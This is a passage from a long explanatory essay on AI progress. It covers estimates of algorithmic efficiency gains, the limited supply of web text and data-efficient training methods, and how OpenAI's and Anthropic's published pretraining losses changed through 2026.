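Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, wrote the newsletter essay that discussed Gundlach's earlier draft. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The table compares this with the other estimates. Some of the yearly rates are calculated from the totals above.

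| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed loss and data | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han | Small models' test scores, including better data | 1.9 |
| Byrnes | Cost of matching GPT-2, without hardware | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss compared with LSTMs, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
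| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Recent models' benchmark scores | 6 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Capability, including all later training | 10 |

The last two estimates cover recent models and measure capability through benchmarks, so they include some improvements that the others leave out. One is the later training that produces reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another is training data aimed at the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. Ho accepts that this could make progress look somewhat faster than it is for ordinary uses.

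Small models also learn from the outputs of larger "teacher" models, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. The resulting gain of more than 30-fold excludes the compute that went into the teacher, so a company without a teacher model could not have made the same saving.

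Estimates from a few recent models are also very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho dismisses this figure, but his other data is noisy too, though less so. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which he worked on, gives a gain of 6 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. When the same study compared individual models directly, its estimates of the yearly improvement at a fixed compute budget differed by a factor of 16. It also had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

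Ho himself finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved efficiency 10 times a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs aren't very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they explain all of it.

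Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that figures like this one count some improvements twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their top speed. It buys more chips, and the extra communication between them reduces this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60. They could fairly call the resulting 1.5-fold increase in training speed algorithmic progress. But anyone who estimates the company's compute by assuming that its chips run at 60 per cent has already counted that increase.

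## Training language models with less data, 2022–2026

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much compute a method saves. Text may become scarcer than compute, because Chinchilla's recipe needs about three times as much text for every tenfold increase in compute. Kim and colleagues estimate that each year web text grows by 3 per cent and pretraining compute grows fourfold.

### How much text there is

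In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of web text from the size of Google's index. Their 2024 revision estimated that the index held about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in these figures gives a median of 510 trillion (95 per cent interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They assumed that 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to use, and that repeating it in training has the effect of three to five times as much text. After these adjustments, Epoch AI puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

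The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, a single training run would use all the available text in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla recipe, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the recipe's tokens per parameter, a training run would use all the text about a year earlier.

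Researchers still use this estimate. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite a stock of 200 to 500 trillion tokens. Newer compute figures also fit the predicted date fairly well. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out when training runs reached about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in mid-2028. This calculation treats all of Grok 4's training as pretraining, so the real date may be somewhat later.

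Paying people to write more would hardly help. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Training on private messages and closed social media might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but Villalobos and colleagues call this a grave violation of privacy.

### How much a person needs

People learn language from far less data than large language models do. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens and a large model to 30 trillion. It describes this as a million-fold difference in efficiency, but its figures give a ratio of 150,000.

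Even that ratio is an imperfect measure of how well a child and a model learn, because a child also sees and touches things and gets answers to questions, while a model learns many languages, several programming languages and more facts than any person knows. Still, the difference is large enough that researchers have looked for ways to use less data in almost every part of training.

### Reading the same text again

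The simplest method is to go through the text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), extended the Chinchilla formula to cover repetition. If a model makes k passes over U distinct tokens, the text is worth

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/R*))]

tokens of fresh text. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With R* at 15, close to the fitted value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the text read once, and ten passes are worth 7.8 times. A hundred passes are worth 16 times, which is also the limit.

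Repetition helps because each update changes the parameters only slightly, so much of a text remains unlearned after one pass. Four passes over a text take the same compute as one pass over four times as much fresh text, and work nearly as well. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding code to the training text can extend the supply by a further factor of two.

The formula overestimates the benefit of very long training, since it implies that more passes over the data never hurt. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested up to 32 repetitions and found that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster than dense ones on every kind of text. This is a problem for developers because the largest models now mostly use the mixture-of-experts design.

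Repetition also makes small experiments misleading. A high-quality dataset used once in a small trial may be repeated dozens of times in the full training run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that a mixture of datasets chosen in the small trial may therefore be wrong for the full run.

### Strict filters or more text

Developers usually discard most web text before training and so repeat the rest more often. Mohri and colleagues tested whether this filtering is worthwhile when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept about half of the sample and the strictest kept 2.1 per cent. They then trained models of increasing size on each version, with more and more passes over the data.

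Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from training on web pages whose words were in random order, presumably because a scrambled page about France still contains the word "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can process junk in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the room to do this.

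The advantage takes a lot of compute to appear. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on text from a common filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that dropping the filter would improve results at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs. Their projection extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive.

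*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, for German, repeating a small, carefully selected set of texts beat training on fresh random web pages, even well beyond four passes. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding above because the German models had a fixed amount of training, and filtering makes good use of limited compute. Discarding text becomes a mistake only when there is enough compute to learn from the rest. Patel and Han cite Mohri's result to support their warning that better datasets may help large models less.

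Some of these filters are hand-written rules. One keeps a page only if it has at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "with". Mohri and colleagues see these hand-written rules as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

### Weight decay and many networks

To discourage memorising, Kim and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so only those that the data keeps pushing up stay large. In their experiments with 200 million tokens, a network with 600 million parameters worked best when each step shrank the parameters by up to 0.32 per cent, whereas the customary setting would shrink them by 0.01 per cent at the same learning rate.

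Under the usual settings, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. With the stronger decay, loss fell steadily with size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the network roughly halves the part of the loss above 3.43, but no single network, however large, gets below that figure.

Averaging the predictions of several networks does get below it. Networks that start from different random parameters learn different patterns from the same text, and the average uses them all. With an unlimited number of networks of 300 million parameters each, the projected loss is 3.34. It falls to 3.27 if each network trains for longer with less weight decay. Each network then overfits, but in a different way, so averaging partly cancels out their errors.

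Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every token, so Kim and colleagues trained a single network of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and beat the 3.43 limit for networks trained in the ordinary way. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, an ensemble given 4 billion tokens beat the standard method given 73 billion.

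### The slowrun

In February 2026 the research group Q Labs turned this approach into a public contest called the NanoGPT Slowrun. Competitors get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, while others cap the training time on a machine with eight GPUs.

The last column of the table shows how much text standard networks would need to reach the same loss, interpolated from a reference curve that *q0* (2026) gives for networks of three sizes. The losses and training times are from Q Labs (2026).

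| Entry | Loss | GPU-hours | Equivalent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, February | 3.402 | 6 | 390 million tokens |
| Eight baseline networks averaged, February | 3.264 | 54 | 520 million |
| Best one-hour run, 26 April | 3.195 | 8 | 610 million |
| Best unlimited run, 23 April | 3.001 | 2,176 | 1.2 billion |

The unlimited record achieves with 100 million tokens what would otherwise take 1.2 billion, but it uses about 350 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. The one-hour track limits compute, which makes the effect of better methods easier to see. In two months, competitors improved the network's design, the order of the text and the training schedule, and averaged the parameters from different points in training. The resulting single network beat eight averaged copies of the baseline with about a seventh of the GPU time. A good part of the data saving therefore came from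 algorithms that needed hardly any extra compute.

Q Labs chose 100 million tokens to keep experiments affordable and says that how well the winning methods scale is an open question. Vegesna and colleagues, who work there, have since fitted a scaling law for fixed data. It adds two terms to the Chinchilla formula. One subtracts the benefit of an ensemble, and the other is a penalty for overfitting:

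P × (k − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

The penalty is zero on the first pass and grows with the number of passes, k, and with the network's size, N, relative to the amount of text, U. P and the exponents are fitted constants. Under the law, the best choice for 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP is an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's recipe would give. This is a very long extrapolation, since they report checking their training settings at only 16 times the compute used to fit them.

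Vegesna and colleagues also suggest that people need so little data because the brain has so many connections. It has about 100 trillion, or 500,000 for each token a person hears or reads, while Chinchilla has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The cognitive scientists had instead taken human learning as evidence for built-in structure. The explanation based on size is tentative because a connection in the brain may not be equivalent to a parameter, and most of the brain does things other than language.

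The same approach works outside language. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) matched the performance of models trained on up to 56 times as much data about molecules, and 24 times as much about DNA and crystals. They used the same recipe for all three, so the reduction in data doesn't depend on knowledge of grammar or chemistry.

### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge, held annually since 2023, also has a scientific aim. It calls for good language models trained on a realistic number of words for a child, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limited one track to 100 million words and another to 10 million, and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may go through the text up to ten times. The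 standard tracks don't restrict FLOP, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

Many strong entries change the training task. A masked model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than always predicting the next word. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into many training examples. The 2025 winner for language tasks on the 10-million-word track adjusted which words it hid as training went on. Diffusion models, which learn to restore text with varying amounts hidden, benefit in a similar way, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they outperform next-word predictors when text is scarce.

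Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* that the winner of this separate Chinese contest also made the network predict each character's pronunciation. This adds human knowledge to the training, but the network still stores what it learns from that knowledge in its parameters.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) tested networks that learn during training how to split words into pieces, under the 2026 rules and with 100 million words.

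| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | Tracking objects | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 74.7 | 16.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-2 with learned splitting | 78.2 | 16.1 | 50.8 |
| Masked model | 74.0 | 17.5 | 49.4 |
| Masked model with learned splitting | 78.2 | 22.3 | 53.7 |

BLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical. All four models scored far above chance on it, but three scored below chance when they had to track what happened to objects in a story. A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but these models learned little else from them.

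### Synthetic text and teachers

A model can also produce training text for another model. OpenAI's models were already generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, the text grows more uniform and less realistic, because rare words and ideas gradually drop out. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic text works best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the answers and so add information that the model didn't have.

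Distillation also helps, by giving a student network more information at each position in the text. Ordinary text provides only the word that came next, but a teacher network can also provide a probability for every other word. After "she poured the tea into the", the text might have "cup", while the teacher also gives some probability to "mug" and "pot" and almost none to "sandwich".

A student model's savings in data, like its savings in compute, leave out what was used to train its teacher. If the teacher was trained on trillions of tokens, a student that needs only a few billion still depends on that larger dataset. The student will also tend to inherit its teacher's gaps and mistakes.

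The objection doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues, whose ensemble of eight models learned from the same 200 million tokens as the other models in the experiment. Even a single teacher the same size as the student lowered the loss. In the slowrun, training each network partly to imitate the one before it cut the loss from 3.166 to 3.126. These teachers required extra compute but no new text. It is less clear whether synthetic text can extend the supply of data for the largest models, which Patel and Han call a crucial question that they did not investigate.

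### Giving a network a symbolic learner's bias

The method closest to symbolic AI starts with a program, by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, that learns artificial languages. A "sentence" in these languages is a string of letters that follows a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB and so on. The program searches for a rule that explains a few example strings, and it favors rules with few parts. It does this using a Bayesian prior, which gives each rule a probability before the program sees any examples. Like Bayesian Program Learning, the program needs few examples because its prior already favors the right kind of rule.

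McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give an LSTM the same preference. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Generate a random language from a symbolic model like Yang and Piantadosi's, which produces simple rules more often than complicated ones.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
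3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's parameters so that its next copy would learn better.

After 25,000 rounds, the network had starting parameters from which it learned such languages quickly. It came close to the symbolic program on 56 languages it had not practised on. An otherwise identical network with random starting parameters needed about ten times as many examples as the program. The trained network was also faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program took between a minute and seven days.

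McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, which was too much text for the symbolic program. The head start lowered the loss by only 0.004 with all the text, but by 0.11 with a small network and 1/32 of the text, so it helped more when data was scarce. It also improved the handling of nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room", which resemble the artificial languages.

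*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired only a good starting point, not a prior. A real prior would keep favouring simple rules throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes, and when Well and colleagues continued, the network overfitted.

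They also objected to the test, which counted only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test, but it ended strings at the right point only up to 38 As, then began stopping too early. The symbolic program had found the rule, which works for strings of any length. An LSTM can count exactly in principle, so Well and colleagues blame the training method.

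*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) argues instead that the starting parameters found by this kind of training do amount to a learned prior. Well and colleagues reply that the mathematical result behind this view depends on conditions that don't hold here. Goodale and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025), propose that the network picks up useful parts, such as a rough counter. They found that practising on one well-chosen language can help as much as practising on 5,000. A preference for simple rules would be hard to learn from one language, so this is good evidence against the original explanation. The network did learn something useful from a symbolic source, but probably not the prior itself.

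### What replaces the missing data

The table applies the tests of structure, operation and origin to the system that each method produces.

| Method | Explicit structure | Stated rules or search | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating text | No | No | Learned from text |
| Weight decay and ensembles | No | No | Learned from text |
| BabyLM's masked models | No | No | Learned mostly from text |
| Distillation and synthetic text | No | No | Learned from other networks, and often text |
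| Yang and Piantadosi's program | Yes | Yes | People wrote the parts; the program finds the rules |
| McCoy and Griffiths' network | No | No | Learned from rule-generated languages, then text |

McCoy and Griffiths modeled their network on a symbolic program, but the network itself is not symbolic. It needed fewer examples of each new language because people had designed a generator that could supply unlimited practice, and a computer had already trained the network on thousands of practice languages.

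Most of the other large savings also replace data with computation, though the amount of computation varies widely. Repeating text a few times takes no more computation than training on the same amount of fresh text, while the slowrun's twelvefold saving took hundreds of times the baseline's GPU time. The main exceptions are better training exercises and network designs, which can save data with little extra computation. A method that needs less data isn't necessarily symbolic, and several of the best ones rely on greater scale, with larger networks and more computation.

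Even if the twelvefold saving held for a model that now needs 30 trillion tokens, the model would still need 2.5 trillion, or 12,500 times as much language as a person learns from. Defenders of symbolic methods can point to this gap, but nobody has shown that either ordinary networks or symbolic methods can close it. On real English, the head start from a symbolic source nearly vanished once the network had 8.5 million words to learn from.

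## Why the leading models improved, 2022–2026

The companies that train the largest models rarely publish how their training runs went, so most of the evidence on methods and data comes from small networks. In late 2026, two of them released part of this record during a debate about how to slow AI development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pretrained) since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better.

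### Two records on two different texts

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The test works only if the models haven't already seen the text. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one staff member calls the internal codebase the best unseen text they have, because they know it isn't public. Anthropic used a different dataset.

The table gives some of the losses reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (the Chinese outlet 机器之心, 2026). The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic ran its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so small differences between the two companies' scores mean little.

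| Model | Loss on its own company's text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
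| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The table's figures are not directly comparable between companies, because some text is easier to predict and companies split text into tokens differently. Nobody believes that Claude 1, from March 2023, predicts text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, as the table would imply if taken literally. Suppose one tokenizer splits a phrase into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half. The average penalty per token is 0.69. If another tokenizer treats the phrase as a single token, an equally good model gives it a probability of one quarter, and the penalty is 1.39. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself names the difficulty of comparing companies as a weakness of the measure.

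### Seven times as fast

Trends within one company's record are safer to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR later widened the factor to between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend, as the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

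A scaling law predicts the opposite if compute grows steadily. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss should fall by less each year.

The line for 2022 to 2025 also obscures when the loss fell. The loss dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

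Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change in trend is less clear than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year from April 2026 to the unreleased November model. Part of this increase may come from counting unreleased models, which enter the record months before a released model would. METR thinks some of the contrast with OpenAI arises because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

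### GPT-4o and o3

If OpenAI's base models barely improved for almost three years, its products must have improved for another reason. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, came out in 2024, and the reasoning model o3 followed within a year. Their losses differ by 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

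GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but it scores only 10 points higher. It also has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic have the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, so they may well share a base model. If so, comparing them would be close to a controlled experiment on later training. But o1 also writes much more before it answers, and the scores don't show how much of the 15.5-point difference came from the training and how much from the extra writing.

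### How reinforcement learning works and what it costs

Reinforcement learning starts with a finished base model. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer software can check, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a final number. One common method scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts the average score from each. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. The method then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a dead end.

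The feedback takes a lot of compute. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and each of the 16 attempts runs to 10,000 tokens, writing the 160,000 tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Learning from them takes another 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 9.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The total is a third more than pretraining on the same number of tokens would take, and it yields 16 right-or-wrong results, while pretraining would have checked 160,000 predictions. The model also has to write its attempts one token at a time, which wastes much of a chip's capacity.

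Longer reasoning takes more compute each time someone uses the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each token takes another 2 FLOP per parameter. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then an answer takes about 50 times as much compute as a direct reply of 200 tokens. The extra reasoning helps little unless training has taught the model to use it well.

Loss reflects almost none of this improvement, because it measures how well the base model predicts the next token without intermediate reasoning steps and before any reinforcement learning.

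Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that this compute had almost reached the amount used for pretraining by the time of Grok 4, in 2025. If so, part of the models' improvement came from a one-time increase. Reinforcement learning that starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute can grow a hundredfold before it matches pretraining, but after that it can grow only about as fast as the total compute budget. The commenter expected this catch-up to put progress less than a year ahead of the longer-term trend.

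The effect was large while it lasted. METR also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length had been doubling every 7 months, but doubled about every 3.5 months among models from 2025, a rate of roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat throughout 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability and finds that progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. It also warns that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so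 their effects are hard to separate.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent) came from something other than a better base model. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models, which are stronger.

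Reinforcement learning is another case where scale and algorithms share the credit. Researchers had to find a training method that kept producing better results with more compute, and companies then applied a great deal of compute to it.

### "The end of scaling"

During the flat years, several well-known researchers said scaling was running out. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, had said in a December 2024 talk that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was going back to an age of research. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that training compute had become a poor guide to what a model can do, because newer small models often beat older large ones.

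Pretraining is still producing gains. OpenAI's own chart of loss is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but loss has since fallen by about 0.15, so the flat stretch was evidently not a limit of the method. That fall is twice what METR's trend for the earlier years would give over three years. Raschka thinks pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention, but this overstates OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

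Hooker's claim has held up better. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, 机器之心 reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a weaker model from the year before, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in capability, and that a company might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

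This doesn't show that compute matters less. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It also estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of the research spending. McCandlish's figure is for single training runs, so, as with distillation, it can leave out a lot of the computation that went into the result.

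So Sutskever was wrong if he meant that more pretraining would bring little improvement, but the evidence from Anthropic supports him if he meant that the next gains would need new ideas as well as bigger training runs.

### Is the 2026 break real?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. One objection is that the test text is code, and companies have been putting more code into their training data. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else.

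Ivanov tested this objection on open models by measuring their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses rose and fell together, and his result hardly depended on which one he used. That is reassuring, but OpenAI's curve comes from text with a single source, while each of Ivanov's categories combined several datasets. Single datasets didn't always agree as closely.

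Mowshowitz mentions two other possible flaws. The first is the sample, which OpenAI admits is small. A small sample may not represent code in general well, but it's less likely to create a false trend, because every model gets the same text. The second is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the newer tokenizer uses longer tokens, the loss per token would rise and hide some real progress. This might explain part of the flat stretch, but a change in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

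Anthropic's record is the best reason to think the acceleration is partly real, because a different company found a faster fall on a different dataset. But a shift towards code in training could have affected both.

A harder problem is that capability scores didn't start improving faster when the loss did. Neither ECI nor METR's index shows a change in trend in early 2026, although METR would have expected one if better base models make more capable systems. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in their loss and in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and the indexes allow long outputs. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and mainly in their loss afterwards, while the scores, which reflect both, rose smoothly.

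METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. The explanation seems to require one source of progress to have slowed just as the other picked up. That would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI moved people and computers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The indexes may also be missing something, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

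### Bigger runs, better data and a backlog of research

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw replied to METR that public information already explains most of the break. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research arriving at once. By then the company also had more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could quickly train a bigger model. Large runs take three to four months by outside estimates, and gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, so there was time for one. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, only that anyone proposing another should have to show that it is better.

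The timing is consistent with a backlog, which would also make 0.156 a year a misleading guide to the future. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.149, an average of about 0.04 a year. If the gains of 2026 include work saved up since 2023, that average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying pace than either of METR's two slopes.

Larger runs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff say that each whole number in a GPT name stands for roughly a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about tenfold. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. At that rate, the 2026 drop of 0.15 would have needed more than 10,000 times the compute, while the compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. This is a crude calculation from one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may have used its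 compute badly, but fixing that would count as better methods.

It is harder to tell whether better data was a cause. Patel and Han found that newer datasets saved more compute than newer model recipes, but only in small models and on test questions. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from dull decisions such as how much code to include. More code in the training data would help people who use the models to write programs, but it would also cause OpenAI's test to overstate how much the model had improved overall, which is Ord's complaint.

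### AI help with AI research

The remaining explanation is that AI systems now speed up AI research. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

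*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

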